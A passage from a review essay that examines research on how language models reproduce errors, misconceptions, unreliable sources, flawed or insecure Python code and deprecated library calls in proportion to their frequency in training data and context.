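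Another experiment used a single false rule of varying length. The rule added a number from a fixed table to the result of a multiplication, and the table had 1, 4, 16 or 64 entries. For models with 86 million parameters, the correct solution's share rose from 55.6% to 71.8% as the table grew when it was compared only with the error in the corpus. When Krestnikov compared it with all the errors the table could have produced, its share fell from 55.6% to 51.3%. A model that hasn't learned a long table spreads its probability over many of the entries, so comparing the correct solution with only one of them overstates the model's preference for it.

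He no longer presents either experiment as evidence for compression, and instead uses both to show how misleading the pairwise test can be. The table experiment also produced an exception to his main finding. When the table had one entry, the false rule was consistent and gave a single wrong answer per problem, yet the correct solution had an advantage at every model size. This rule changed only the first multiplication in a solution and left the remaining steps correct, but whether that explains the exception is unknown.

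### Errors the model can predict

A further experiment suggests that a model's preference depends on whether it can predict which error is coming. Krestnikov always measured the correct answer against the same set of about 17 possible errors, and varied only how errors were chosen for the corpus. In one corpus the choice was random. In another, it depended on the last digit of one number in the problem, so the wrong answers to all problems where that number ended in 3, for example, were off by the same amount.

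At 474 million parameters, the correct answer's share was 54.9% when the choice was random and 43.4% when the choice depended on that digit. The gap was similar at every size from 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters. When the choice depended on the sum of two or three digits, which is harder to learn, the share was about 49%. When it depended on all the numbers in the problem, the models never learned the pattern, and the share was 54.8%, about the same as for a random choice. Models that can't learn the strict pattern behind an error therefore prefer the correct answer about as much as they do when the error is random.

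The drop to 43.4% does not show that the models came to favour the false answers. The correct answer still had 65.1% of the probability when compared with only the error that the pattern selected. The total for all errors was higher because the models also gave probability to other errors. They may just have become less sure of the correct answer, but the saved results are not enough to tell. The problems in the two corpora also differed, so the models may not have been equally good at the underlying arithmetic.

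If these results carry over to ordinary text, a base model should reproduce a popular misconception about as often as its frequency implies, and scattered mistakes somewhat less often. Whether they carry over is very uncertain, because nearly all the evidence comes from artificial mathematics problems and from models far smaller than commercial ones. The corrected measure also requires a complete list of possible errors, which is rarely available for ordinary text. Wikipedia paragraphs with just one name to replace had about 2,800 possible false versions. Even a model trained only on true paragraphs gave the true version just 5.6% of the probability, so the measure could not be used to detect the effect of errors.

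### Truthful and untruthful sources

In Krestnikov's main experiments, nothing in a problem indicates whether the solution that follows will be right, but ordinary text contains many clues of this kind. For example, a health agency's page differs in style and vocabulary from one that promotes a conspiracy theory, and a model could use those differences to predict which claims come next.

Joshi, Rando and colleagues (2023), in *Personas as a way to Model Truthfulness in Language Models*, propose that models learn to recognize truthful text across subjects by modeling "personas". A persona is a group of sources that share features such as formality and tend to be truthful or untruthful together. On this account, a model that infers from the context that a text belongs to the truthful group can continue it truthfully, even on a subject where it has never encountered the text's source.

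The researchers tested this with invented arithmetic. Each operator had two possible meanings, so combining 3 and 2 might give 5 (addition) or 1 (subtraction), and the researchers randomly chose one meaning as true. Every equation began with a label for its source. Some sources nearly always used the true meanings and others the false ones. For several sources, the model saw examples of only three of the four operators.

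When the training data contained a clear group of truthful sources, the model gave mostly true answers on the fourth operator for a source that had been truthful on the other three, and mostly false answers for one that had been untruthful on them. In a comparison corpus, the main sources were each truthful about a different pair of operators, so there was no truthful group. The model then gave mostly false answers on the fourth operator even for the most truthful source, because the source most similar to it used the false meaning for that operator.

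This is good evidence that a small model can group sources by their record and apply that record to new cases, but it is not evidence that the model prefers truth. The researchers chose the true meanings at random, so swapping the labels "true" and "false" would leave the experiment unchanged. The model learned which sources agree with one another, and its continuations matched the untruthful sources as closely as the truthful ones.

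Joshi and colleagues also fine-tuned Alpaca, an early instruction-tuned model, on true answers to some of the TruthfulQA questions. By human judgement, its truthfulness on the remaining questions rose from 32% to 58%. Fine-tuning on false answers reduced it to 7%. The remaining questions concerned unrelated facts, so the model must have learned something more general. It may have learned to write like a truthful source, but the researchers acknowledge that it may only have learned to answer "no" more often. On a separate set of misconceptions, fine-tuning on true answers raised truthfulness only from 54% to 59%, which is well within the margin of error.

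### Truth without differences in style

A persona might be only a style. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) asked whether a model can learn to separate true statements from false ones when the two look alike. They propose that it can if true statements tend to appear near other true statements, and false ones near other false ones.

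Suppose that 80% of short texts contain two true statements and the other 20% contain two random ones. A model that ignores the first statement does best by giving the true version of the second a probability of about 80% every time. A model that recognizes whether the first statement was true can give the true version close to 100% in one case and close to zero in the other. If ρ is the proportion of true texts, and there are many possible false statements, this reduces the average loss on the second statement by

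H(ρ) = −ρ log ρ − (1 − ρ) log(1 − ρ),

which is 0.50 at ρ = 0.8, using natural logarithms. This is frequency matching within a context, where the context is the accuracy of the preceding statement.

Small models trained on such texts learned to distinguish true ones from false ones. In one typical experiment, they memorized the individual facts within about 1,000 training steps, but their internal states did not clearly separate true texts from false ones until about step 7,500. Llama-3-8B, a much larger model, also behaved as the theory predicts. The correct ending of a test sentence was about 4.6 times less probable after two false sentences than after two true ones.

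The evidence that real text has this structure is weaker. In a set of news articles with labeled events, Ravfogel and colleagues found that two "certainly false" events occurred in the same article about twice as often as chance would predict. But these labels record whether an article presents an event as having happened, so an accurate report that a merger fell through would count as false. The clustering may therefore have little to do with misinformation.

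The true answer in these experiments is also the one that appears most often with a given subject. *Represented but misread* (2026) separated the two in larger models by testing the base versions of OLMo 2 7B and Apertus 1.5 8B on negated statements about cities and countries. For example, "Paris is not in Japan" is true, although Paris and Japan do not belong together. The internal pattern that separated true from false in simple statements gave the wrong result for negated ones, because it tracked whether the city and country matched and ignored the "not". The Apertus base model's answers also tended to rank false negated statements above true ones, even though its internal state contained enough information to classify every statement correctly. Instruction tuning corrected both models' answers.

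### Labels that identify the source

In most training text, the model has to infer the source, but some researchers have added explicit labels to test whether models use them. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) trained models on invented biographies and measured how many facts each model stored per parameter. When seven-eighths of the text was "junk", the models stored up to 20 times less of the useful information from the same number of exposures. When every useful text began with a special token, the reduction was only twofold. Allen-Zhu and Li compare this to putting "wikipedia.org" at the start of every Wikipedia paragraph, and conclude that a model can learn on its own which sources are useful.

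However, the junk consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people, not falsehoods. Most of these people appeared at most once, while each useful biography appeared 100 times. When the junk instead repeated facts about only 1,000 people, it did no harm even without the token. The token therefore marked texts whose facts would come up again, and the experiment did not test how a model chooses between two sources that disagree.

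Labels also help in pretraining on real web pages, but it is unclear why. In *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025), a model whose training documents began with their web addresses needed only 60 billion tokens to match the test scores of an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. Labels giving each document's quality score or topic made no noticeable difference. *Beyond URLs* (2025) found that such labels do speed up training, but only when they are detailed enough. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) offers two possible explanations. The model may learn to give priority to useful sources, or the labels may only help it group the text, without indicating which groups are better. That study got similar results with topic labels generated by another model, which fits the grouping explanation at least as well as the first.

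Labels can also hurt performance. In experiments with artificial languages, *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) found that models trained with labels were worse than models trained without them at inferring a text's type from a short prompt, but about as good with longer prompts. A model that always has a label during training may learn less about the clues in the text itself.

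### Learning which source to believe

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023) used two tags that differed only in reliability. They replaced the names of famous people with random strings, so that "xyz" might stand for Cleopatra, and fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model on questions and answers about these strings. The training data also included definitions linking the strings to names. Definitions that began with one random tag always agreed with the answers (if xyz was defined as Cleopatra, the answers were about a queen), while those that began with another tag never did.

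The researchers then trained the model on definitions of new strings, some with the reliable tag and some with the unreliable one, but without any questions. When they asked about the new strings, its answers reflected the definitions with the reliable tag more than the others. The effect was small but consistent over 20 repetitions, and it became noticeable only in models with at least a billion parameters. Since the tags were meaningless strings, the model must have learned the difference between them from the earlier data.

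In this experiment, tags marking definitions as reliable or unreliable could outweigh direct evidence. In one variation, each tag was correct 95% of the time, so a few definitions tagged "reliable" contradicted the answers in the training data. The model absorbed these false definitions more than it absorbed true ones tagged "unreliable". When the tags were correct only half the time, they had no effect, and how much the model absorbed a definition depended on whether it fitted the answers.

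*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) proposes that the model infers which sources are reliable from facts scattered across its training data. Krasheninnikov and colleagues more cautiously suggest that training may simply have given definitions with the reliable tag more influence on the model's later answers. Neither account easily explains why, when asked directly whom a string stood for, the model did better on definitions with a completely new tag than on those with the reliable tag. The model may have learned to discount the unreliable source more than to favour the reliable one.

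### Formal style and agreement with the majority

Real web pages rarely carry reliability labels, but their style might serve the same purpose. In *Formality is Favored*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned the open model LLaMA-2-7B on biographies of 1,000 invented people. Each person had two conflicting sets of details, such as different birthplaces and employers. One set appeared in five texts in one style, and the other in five texts in another. They then checked which version of each detail the model gave a higher probability.

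| Styles compared | Share of details on which the model favoured the first style |
|---|---|
| Newspaper and novel | 63.9% |
| Newspaper and social media | 60.7% |
| Scientific report and novel | 61.8% |
| Scientific report and social media | 59.1% |
| Newspaper and scientific report | 50.3% |
| Correct spelling and poor spelling | 59.5% |

None of the details was true and the conflicting versions were equally common, so neither truth nor frequency can explain the models' preference for texts that look reliable. Mass splitting can't explain it either, because each detail had only one version in each style. A match between the training and test styles can't explain it, since models still preferred the newspaper version to the novel version 64.8% of the time when the test sentences read like a novel. Larger Pythia models more strongly preferred newspapers to social media, and the rate reached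 77.3% at 6.9 billion parameters. As with other pairwise tests, these figures don't measure how often a model would generate each version.

Li and colleagues suggest that models favour formal texts because those texts usually agree with the rest of the training data. To test this, they invented two groups of newspapers. For some people in the training data, most of the other biographies agreed with the newspapers in one group. Other people appeared only in two conflicting reports, one from each group. For these people, the trained model tended to favour the group that had agreed with the majority elsewhere. When the other biographies supported both groups equally, the model favoured neither.

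The same method also changed the model's existing preference for newspaper style. The preference disappeared when the additional biographies supported newspapers and novels equally, and the model came to favour novels when the biographies supported them nine times out of ten. This suggests that quality signals get much of their influence from how often they agree with other texts. The model learns to favour a style that agrees with most other texts, and continues to favour it when the two sides are equally common.

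This mechanism depends on agreement with the majority, so if most texts on a subject repeated the same misconception, a model would learn to prefer the kinds of texts that repeat it. Li and colleagues tested the mechanism only in fine-tuning on synthetic biographies, because the equivalent pretraining experiment would have cost too much. It remains untested whether formal style has the same influence when a model learns from trillions of words.

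### Credible sources against repetition

Testing the quality of sources against their number is easier in a prompt, because it requires no training. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 instruction-tuned models two conflicting tables of facts about an invented person, place or product, and named a source for each table. The models generally favoured government agencies over newspapers, and newspapers over private individuals and social media users. The facts and sources were fictional, so the models could not have relied on prior knowledge of either.

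Repetition reversed this ranking. When two social media users supplied the same table, all 13 models favoured it over the government's version, with an average shift of 34 percentage points. The shift was almost as large, at 30 points, when one user's table appeared twice, even though the repeat added no evidence. When the table appeared once, with both users named above it, the shift was only 6 points and the models still favoured the government's version. The models responded much more to the repeated text than to the number of people who supported it.

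Models also differ a great deal in how they respond when told how reliable a source is. *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026) tested models with prompts that attributed a wrong answer to a source and gave the source's reliability. A Gemma model adopted the wrong answer 1.3% of the time when the source was described as 20% reliable, and 58.6% of the time when it was described as 90% reliable. A Qwen model adopted it between 26% and 28% of the time regardless of the stated reliability. The Gemma model's response isn't necessarily a fault, since following a source that is right 90% of the time may be reasonable.

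These are effects of text in the prompt, and text in the training data may not work the same way. The 13 models had also been through post-training, which may have created or strengthened their ranking of sources. Further training can change the balance between credibility and repetition. Schuster and colleagues fine-tuned a small Gemma model to give the same answer whether or not a table appeared twice, and instructed it to consider the sources' credibility. Together these measures reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79%, while the model kept at least 72.5% of its original preference for the more credible source.

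## Flawed Python functions: the rate in the data and the rate in the output

Flaws in code are easier to count than most practices, because a program can search both millions of functions (self-contained pieces of code that each do one job) and a model's output for the same known mistake. In *Quality In, Quality Out*, Improta, Tufano and colleagues (2025) compared the rate of flaws in a large set of Python functions with the rate in the output of a model fine-tuned on those functions. They then removed the flawed functions and trained the model again.

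### Static analysis

Improta and colleagues used Semgrep, a static analysis tool, which means it checks code without running it. Semgrep compares code with a set of rules, each describing one kind of flaw. One rule, for example, matches any use of MD5, an outdated method of computing a digital fingerprint. They ran 686 rules, 582 of them about security. The others cover correctness, best practice (such as setting a time limit on a web request), maintainability (such as avoiding code that does nothing), compatibility and performance. Each match is an issue, and a function with at least one issue counts as flawed.

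Two of the researchers checked 400 randomly chosen issues by hand and confirmed 97.75% of them. Semgrep therefore rarely raises false alarms, but this check doesn't measure how many flaws it misses. *Bridging Generation and Training* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites another detector that found only 79% of the insecure patterns its 189 rules were supposed to cover.

The rate also depends heavily on the tool. Siddiq, Majumder and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Code Smells in Transformer-based Code Generation Techniques*, ran two tools on a filtered version of CodeSearchNet, a popular collection of functions for training models. Pylint, which checks style as well as likely errors, flagged 97% of the Python functions. Bandit, which looks only for security problems, flagged about 5%. In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) ran Bandit on 113,811 functions from CodeSearchNet,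 and it flagged 6%. Many of Pylint's warnings concerned bad indentation and long lines, which Improta and colleagues had eliminated by automatically reformatting all their code. A rate of flaws in training data is therefore comparable with a rate in the output only if the same tool measured both.

### Training with and without the flawed functions

Improta and colleagues took Python functions from The Stack, a public collection of code. They paired each function with a description of what it does and its signature, the line that gives its name and inputs. They fine-tuned DeepSeek-Coder 1.3B, a small open model for writing code, on 4,413,130 functions, then had it complete another 551,641 functions from their descriptions and signatures.

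Next, they removed the 5.8% of training functions that Semgrep had flagged or that contained a syntax error. They fine-tuned the original model again on the remaining 4,156,154 functions and gave it the same test.

| | Training data | Original model | Fine-tuned on all functions | Fine-tuned on clean functions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed functions | 4.98% | 7.09% | 5.85% | 2.16% |
| Functions with syntax errors | 0.84% | 15.45% | 7.13% | 6.68% |
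| Issues per 100 functions | 7.0 | 11.4 | 13.3 | 4.1 |
| Programming problems solved (pass@1) | – | 39% | 51% | 50% |

The issues per 100 functions are calculated from the totals that Improta and colleagues report. The last row gives results on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems with tests. Pass@1 is the share of problems for which a model's first attempt passes all the tests.

The model trained on all the functions produced flawed ones 5.85% of the time, close to the 4.98% rate in its training data, as frequency matching predicts. However, this result doesn't show whether the model matched the overall frequency of flaws or their frequency within each context. The test descriptions came from the same collection as the training functions, so the mix of contexts was probably about the same, and either kind of matching would give a rate near 5%.

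Removing the flawed functions from the training data cut the rate of flawed functions in the output by 63%, which is strong evidence that they had caused many of the flaws. For example, when asked for a function that hashes (computes a fingerprint of) a vehicle's listing number, the model trained on everything used MD5, while the model trained on clean functions used the more secure SHA-256. Improta and colleagues did not compare this with removing the same number of functions at random. But shrinking the training set by only 5.8% is unlikely to explain such a large drop, especially since the two models solved almost the same number of HumanEval problems.

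The paper also reports an odds ratio of 6.37, but this appears to compare only the prompts on which just one of the two models produced a flawed function. Over all prompts, the model trained on all the data produced flawed functions 2.7 times as often as the other.

Semgrep both cleaned the training data and graded the output, so the experiment measures how well the model learned to avoid patterns that Semgrep recognizes. Flaws that Semgrep misses stayed in the training data, and their rate in the output may not have changed. Some of the improvement may also matter little in practice. For example, Semgrep flags the use of MD5 to label vehicle listings, which is probably harmless if nobody relies on the result for security.

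The experiment is also limited because it changed only the fine-tuning data. DeepSeek-Coder had already been pretrained on 2 trillion tokens, 87% of them code, and Improta and colleagues had no access to that corpus. They call the original model "pre-trained only", but they used a version that its developers had already tuned to follow instructions, so its rate of 7.09% is not a base model's rate either. If fine-tuning had made the model match its new examples perfectly, training on clean functions would have eliminated the flaws that Semgrep detects. The remaining 2.16% may come from habits learned in pretraining or from mistakes the model didn't learn from flawed code, and the experiment can't separate the two.

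### The mix of flaws

Flawed functions make up about the same share of the training data as of the output of the model trained on it, but the types of flaw differ greatly. Best-practice issues make up about 53% of the issues in the training data but 25% of those in the output. Maintainability issues rise from about 20% to 65%, and security issues fall from about 20% to 7%.

The percentages for the output are clearly shares of all issues, and those for the training data probably are too. Improta and colleagues describe the best-practice figure for the training data as a share of issues, but the security and maintainability figures as shares of flawed functions. However, the training-data percentages add up to about 100%, as shares of issues must. Shares of functions would probably add up to more, because one function can have several types of issue.

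Even so, comparing shares is misleading, because the output has nearly twice as many issues per function as the training data. A large rise in one type makes every other type look rarer. Multiplying each share by the total number of issues gives a better comparison.

| Type of issue | Per 100 functions in the training data | Per 100 in the output, trained on all functions | Per 100 in the output, trained on clean functions |
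|---|---|---|---|
| Best practice | 3.7 | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| Maintainability | 1.4 | 8.7 | 2.5 |
| Security | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Correctness | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Best-practice issues were almost as common in the output as in the training data, although their share of the total had halved. They also fell by about three-quarters after cleaning, so their results are close to what frequency matching predicts. Security issues were somewhat rarer in the output than in the data, but this is weak evidence that the model produces secure code more often than frequency matching predicts. If the 20% is a share of flawed functions after all, the data may contain only about 1.0 security issue per 100 functions, close to the 0.9 in the output.

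Maintainability issues were about six times as common in the output as in the training data. Uncertainty about the denominators can't explain this, since even the interpretation that allows the most maintainability issues in the training data gives only about 3 per 100 functions. Improta and colleagues trace most of the increase to two patterns that are rare in code people write. The model often left out the parentheses needed to call a function, writing "self.is_ready" instead of "self.is_ready()". It also wrote pointless conditionals that did the same thing whether the condition was true or false.

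Cleaning the training data reduced maintainability issues in the model's output by about 71%, so the flawed examples contributed to them. It is unclear why the model produced these flaws far more often than they appeared in the data. Repetition may have inflated the count, since a model that gets stuck repeating a flawed line adds an issue each time. Flawed functions averaged 2.3 issues in the output, compared with 1.4 in the training data. Counting the functions with each type of issue, rather than the issues themselves, would show how much of the increase comes from repetition.

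### Syntax errors

Syntax errors, by contrast, affected 0.84% of the training functions but 7.13% of the output. Removing all the training functions in which the researchers had found them reduced the output rate only to 6.68%, or by about 2,500 functions out of 551,641. Some of the remaining errors may reflect pretraining, but most are probably the model's own mistakes. Before fine-tuning, the model made more than twice as many syntax errors, so fine-tuning helped even when the data included some broken code.

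A model can make syntax errors without copying them from its training data. One misplaced token is enough, whereas writing MD5 instead of SHA-256 requires having learned a coherent but worse method somewhere. If each token in a 100-token function has a 0.07% chance of breaking the grammar, about 7% of such functions will contain a syntax error, however clean the training data was. Like the invented birthdays discussed by Kalai and Vempala, these errors can be common in the output but rare or absent in the training text.

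They also slightly distort the other comparison, because Improta and colleagues counted functions with syntax errors separately from flawed ones. Among functions with valid syntax, 5.0% of those in the training data and 6.3% of those in the output were flawed, a slightly wider gap than in the headline figures.

### Weaker comparisons of data and output

Siddiq and colleagues had looked for the same link three years earlier. They counted code smells, signs of poor design or careless coding that don't necessarily break a program, in three training sets. Pylint flagged 97% of the functions in the filtered CodeSearchNet data, 69% of the samples in APPS (solutions to programming puzzles) and 39% of those in Code Clippy (files from GitHub). They then examined 16,400 outputs from ten versions of GPT-Neo, a model with 125 million parameters. Most of the versions had been fine-tuned on one or more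 of these training sets.

Some of the most common smells in the data were also widespread in the output. All ten versions used undefined variables and wrote overlong lines. But one of the ten was the original GPT-Neo, which had not been fine-tuned on these collections, so they can't be the only source of the smells. Undefined variables may also come partly from how researchers build the datasets. A function cut out of a larger program often refers to something defined elsewhere in that program, and a model trained on such fragments may learn to write functions with the same gaps.

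Siddiq and colleagues concluded that smells leak from the training data into the output, but *Investigating The Smells of LLM-generated Code* (Paul, Zhu and Bayley, 2025) points out that they did not test for a correlation or for causation. The two versions trained only on CodeSearchNet, the collection with the largest share of flagged samples, had smells in 67% and 69% of their outputs, against 17% for the version trained on APPS. This difference may mostly reflect how often each version wrote valid Python. Syntax errors generally prevent Pylint from analysing code, and 82% of the APPS version's outputs contained them. If Pylint found smells only in the other 18%, nearly all the outputs it could analyse had one.

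Paul and colleagues compared Java code from four models with solutions by textbook authors and professional programmers. The models' code had 63% more code smells on average, and it was worst on the same topics and difficulty levels as the human code. The models may be reproducing the smells typical of each context, or models and people may both write worse code when a task is hard. The human solutions were also a benchmark rather than the models' training data.

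Xia and Alalfi used a better design, similar to Improta and colleagues', but their test was too small. They fine-tuned CodeT5, an older code model, once on all 113,811 functions and once without the 6,965 that Bandit had flagged. They then gave each model five prompts likely to elicit insecure code, such as a request to run a command or decode a file. They ran each prompt three times, and each model produced the same output every time. Most of the outputs were useless, and one was mostly the same two lines repeated dozens of times.

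Only one prompt, which asked for a function to look up a user in a database, produced code that could be judged for security. The model trained on everything inserted the username directly into the query, which can let an attacker change what the query does. The other model used placeholders, which are safer, although its code also needed repairs. Xia and Alalfi call their results "weak but supporting evidence". A single pair of answers is consistent with a real effect, but it isn't enough to estimate how often either model writes insecure code.

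Researchers can also repair flawed functions instead of removing them, which keeps the rest of each function in the training set. *Clean Code, Better Models* (2025) did this for CodeSearchNet with an automatic tool. Paul and colleagues report that the tool removed 91.6% of the smells, and that fine-tuning on the repaired code reduced smells in the output of two larger models by 79.6% and 83.1%. These reductions are larger than the 63% that Improta and colleagues got by filtering, but the studies used different models and tools, so they don't show that repair works better.

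### Controlled experiments in the wider literature

Controlled experiments like these are a minority. A systematic review by He and colleagues of 114 papers on the quality of training data and generated code found that 67 connected a problem in the data with a problem in the output. Fourteen linked incorrect, incomplete or outdated training code to incorrect output, and ten linked vulnerable training code to insecure output. However, the evidence ranges from experiments that change the data to authors' suggestions about what might explain their results. Some papers only measure how often commercial coding assistants write vulnerable code. The reviewers say that few studies change one property of the data while keeping the model and the way it generates code the same.

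The review's counts therefore show how much attention each link has received, not how strong it is. Only one paper in the review connects poor maintainability in training data with poor maintainability in output, and that connection is the authors' interpretation. The review cites Improta and colleagues for the small fall in syntax errors but omits their much larger result for flawed functions from its survey of these links.

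In another controlled study, described by Improta and colleagues, Cotroneo and colleagues varied the proportion of vulnerable functions in fine-tuning sets of fewer than 700 examples. The rate of vulnerable output rose more than proportionally, which is a stronger effect than frequency matching would predict. But these small, artificial sets were meant to simulate an attack on the training data, so the results may be a poor guide to ordinary training.

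He and colleagues also cite a controlled experiment on pretraining data. In *Rewriting Pre-Training Data Boosts LLM Performance in Math and Code*, Fujii, Tajima and colleagues (2025) continued pretraining Llama-3.1-8B for 50 billion tokens, of which 16% were Python code and the rest ordinary text in several languages. One run used the code as it was. For another, they first removed the 9.7% of code samples that failed to compile, meaning Python could not translate them into a form it can run. Everything else stayed the same, including the total amount of training.

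He and colleagues summarize the result as an improvement in correctness, but it was small and inconsistent. At the end of training, the filtered run scored 37.9% on HumanEval, compared with 36.9% without the filter. On HumanEval+, which tests the same problems more thoroughly, it scored 31.1%, compared with 31.4%. The filtered run had been ahead on HumanEval+ for the first 30 billion tokens, so the filter may have helped the model learn faster without improving its final score. Differences this small could also be due to chance. More importantly, the experiment measured how many problems the model solved, not how often its code failed to compile, so it can't show whether the model reproduced syntax errors less often.

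A later step in the same project gives clearer evidence that a practice can carry over from pretraining data. Fujii and colleagues had another model rewrite the remaining code to follow a style guide, which included changing function names to lowercase words joined by underscores. The model trained on the rewritten code scored 48.6% on HumanEval, compared with 39.5% for a model trained on code that had only been filtered. On another benchmark, MBPP, its score fell by about 10 points. Many MBPP tasks require unconventional function names such as "is_Power_Of_Two". The model tended to write these names in the style of its training data instead, so the tests could not find the functions.

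## Insecure and outdated code: how the surrounding code changes the rate

The experiment by Improta and colleagues could not distinguish the effect of a practice's overall frequency from the effect of its frequency within each context. Separating them requires some prompts from code in which the practice is common and others from code in which it is rare. Code written for old and new versions of the same software provides both.

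### Deprecated library calls

Most programs call functions from libraries, which are collections of ready-made code. When a library's developers deprecate a function, they advise programmers to stop using it and often name a replacement. In 2021, for example, the developers of PyTorch, a machine-learning library, deprecated "torch.lstsq" in favour of "torch.linalg.lstsq". Old code stays online, so a corpus of public code is likely to contain both functions.

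Wang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Meet Library Evolution*, collected 145 pairs of old and new calls from eight Python libraries. In public code, they found 9,022 functions that used an old call and 19,103 that used its replacement. They cut off each function just before the line with the call and had seven models write the next line, without telling the models which library version to use.

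Only 9% to 23% of completions, depending on the model, used either call, since there are often other reasonable ways to continue. The table gives the share of these completions that used the deprecated call.

| Model | Inside outdated functions | Inside up-to-date functions | All functions |
|---|---|---|---|
| CodeGen, 350 million parameters | 77.7% | 9.0% | 24.9% |
| CodeGen, 2 billion | 89.6% | 11.3% | 32.6% |
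| CodeGen, 6 billion | 90.0% | 11.1% | 34.2% |
| DeepSeek-Coder, 1.3 billion | 69.7% | 11.6% | 27.2% |
| StarCoder2, 3 billion | 79.4% | 17.0% | 34.4% |
| CodeLlama, 7 billion | 86.9% | 12.1% | 34.2% |
| GPT-3.5 | 85.7% | 17.8% | 37.4% |

Outdated functions make up 32% of the total, and the models used deprecated calls at a similar rate overall, 25% to 37% of the time. But no model's rate was close to 32% within either kind of function. The overall rate averages a high rate in outdated functions and a low one in up-to-date functions, so it depends on the mix of prompts. If half the prompts had come from outdated functions, CodeLlama's overall rate would have been about 47%.

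To find what distinguishes the code around old calls from the code around new ones, Wang and colleagues compared the variable and function names surrounding each pair of calls. On average, only about 27% of the names appeared around both. Some clues are explicit, such as a check at the start of one up-to-date function that the installed version of PyTorch is at least 1.9, the version in which the developers deprecated "torch.lstsq". The researchers did not change individual names to find out which ones the models relied on.

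The models always output the most likely token, which probably exaggerates the contrast. But the contrast also appears in the models' probabilities. In all six open models, the old call was on average more probable than the new one in outdated functions and less probable in up-to-date ones.

Memorization is a more serious problem. The functions were public, so the models may have trained on many of them and recalled the next line. The large number of completions that used neither call shows that the models didn't recall most of the functions. But any functions they did recall would be overrepresented among the completions that used one of the two calls, which are the only ones counted.

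### Frequencies in individual libraries

The counts come from a code search, not any model's training corpus, and Wang and colleagues treat them only as a proxy. Still, the totals allow a rough comparison for each library. The last column again covers only completions that used one of the two calls, and the ranges show how results varied across models.

| Library | Share of functions found that use an old call | Share of completions that used the old call |
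|---|---|---|
| SciPy | 14% | 30–50% |
| NumPy | 16% | under 20% |
| TensorFlow | 24% | under 25% |
| seaborn | 40% | 20–60% |
| PyTorch | 42% | 50–70% |
| scikit-learn | 45% | under 20% |
| pandas | 50% | 30–80% |
| Transformers | 61% | 40–100% |

The two columns roughly agree for most libraries. This is weak evidence for frequency matching, because the prompts are the same functions that produced the counts, so a model that continued every function as its author had would also reproduce the shares. SciPy and scikit-learn are more informative, because there the models used old calls at rates far above and far below those in the counts.

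Wang and colleagues propose that models confuse two calls more often when programmers use them in similar ways. PyTorch's developers moved many calls to a new location without changing how they work, so the surrounding code gives little indication of which version to use. The names around old and new calls overlap most in Transformers, where deprecated calls were also very common. But the pattern is inconsistent, because the overlap is lowest in seaborn, where some models still used the old call about 60% of the time. The training data may also have been older than the code in the search, and so have contained a higher proportion of old calls. That could help explain the results for SciPy, but not those for scikit-learn.

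### Newer models and changing libraries

Small open code models still use deprecated calls inside up-to-date functions. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Use a Cannon to Kill a Fly*, reused the 145 pairs and found more than 900 such cases for each of three models, counting only prompts on which a model chose the old call in all three attempts. Liu, He and colleagues (2026), in *What Was Once Learned May Need to Be Unlearned*, counted prompts on which a model used the old call at least once in five attempts, and found between 2,117 and 3,043 cases per model. Both studies discarded the prompts on which the models did not use the old call, so they show that models still use deprecated calls but not how often.

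Liu, He and colleagues also trained the models to stop using the old calls. This was much harder for calls deprecated after a model's training data ended. Frequency could explain the difference, since that data would contain few examples of the replacements, but the researchers did not count them.

Larger and newer models have a related weakness. In *LibEvoBench*, Cipollone, Titov and colleagues (2026) tested models on successive versions of PyTorch, NumPy and SciPy. GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 5 to 10 points lower on calls that had changed between versions than on calls that hadn't. Many of the wrong answers were real calls from the right library, and some of the wrong parameters would have been correct in another version. The models worked without tools or extended reasoning, so a coding assistant that can look up documentation may do better.

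In the same study, adding a description of what the missing call does, with the call's name removed, raised accuracy by 10 to 20 points. Adding a comment that named the required library version made no measurable difference. Oddly, models respond to clues in the surrounding code but not to a direct statement of the version. This may be because programmers normally list versions in a separate file, so version numbers rarely appear in the training text next to the calls they apply to. The surrounding code may also have made the comment redundant.

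Models can fail to apply a change even when the prompt describes it. Ashik, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When LLMs Lag Behind*, gave 11 mostly small or older models short descriptions of library changes made after the models' training data ended. The models at least partly adopted the change in 74.64% of cases, but only 42.55% of that code ran. With full documentation, 66.36% ran. Omissions accounted for more of the failures to adopt a change (42.1%) than use of the old call did (16.4%).

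### Codex after buggy code

In 2021, OpenAI tested how surrounding code affects Codex, the model behind the first version of the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. It gave Codex programming problems preceded by three solved examples. The example solutions either were correct or contained subtle bugs, such as a count that was off by one. Codex wrote worse code after the buggy examples, and the gap grew with the size of the model. Telling Codex to write correct code even if the earlier code had bugs helped only a little.

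Conditional frequency can explain this result if buggy code tends to follow buggy code in the training text and larger models are better at picking up the pattern. Lack of ability can't explain it, because the same models did better on the same problems after correct examples. Unusual bugs may have confused the models, but OpenAI thought this unlikely because it had chosen kinds of bug that are common on GitHub.

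OpenAI also had Codex models of different sizes write code to create encryption keys or set up encryption. It counted the code as clearly insecure if an RSA key was shorter than 2,048 bits or if the code used a mode of the AES cipher that experts advise against. The models often chose these settings, and the rate showed no clear trend across a roughly tenfold range of model sizes. We would expect this if every model chose weak settings as often as they follow similar code in the training data. But the test used only five prompts, and OpenAI did not report how common weak settings were in that data.

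### The original vulnerability or the later fix

In the study of deprecated calls, the code before the old call differed from the code before the new one. Asare, Nagappan and Asokan (2022), in *Is GitHub's Copilot as Bad as Humans at Introducing Vulnerabilities in Code?*, tested cases where the same code preceded both a flaw and its correction. They took 153 known vulnerabilities from open-source C and C++ projects, deleted the flawed lines and everything after them, and accepted Copilot's first suggestion for what came next.

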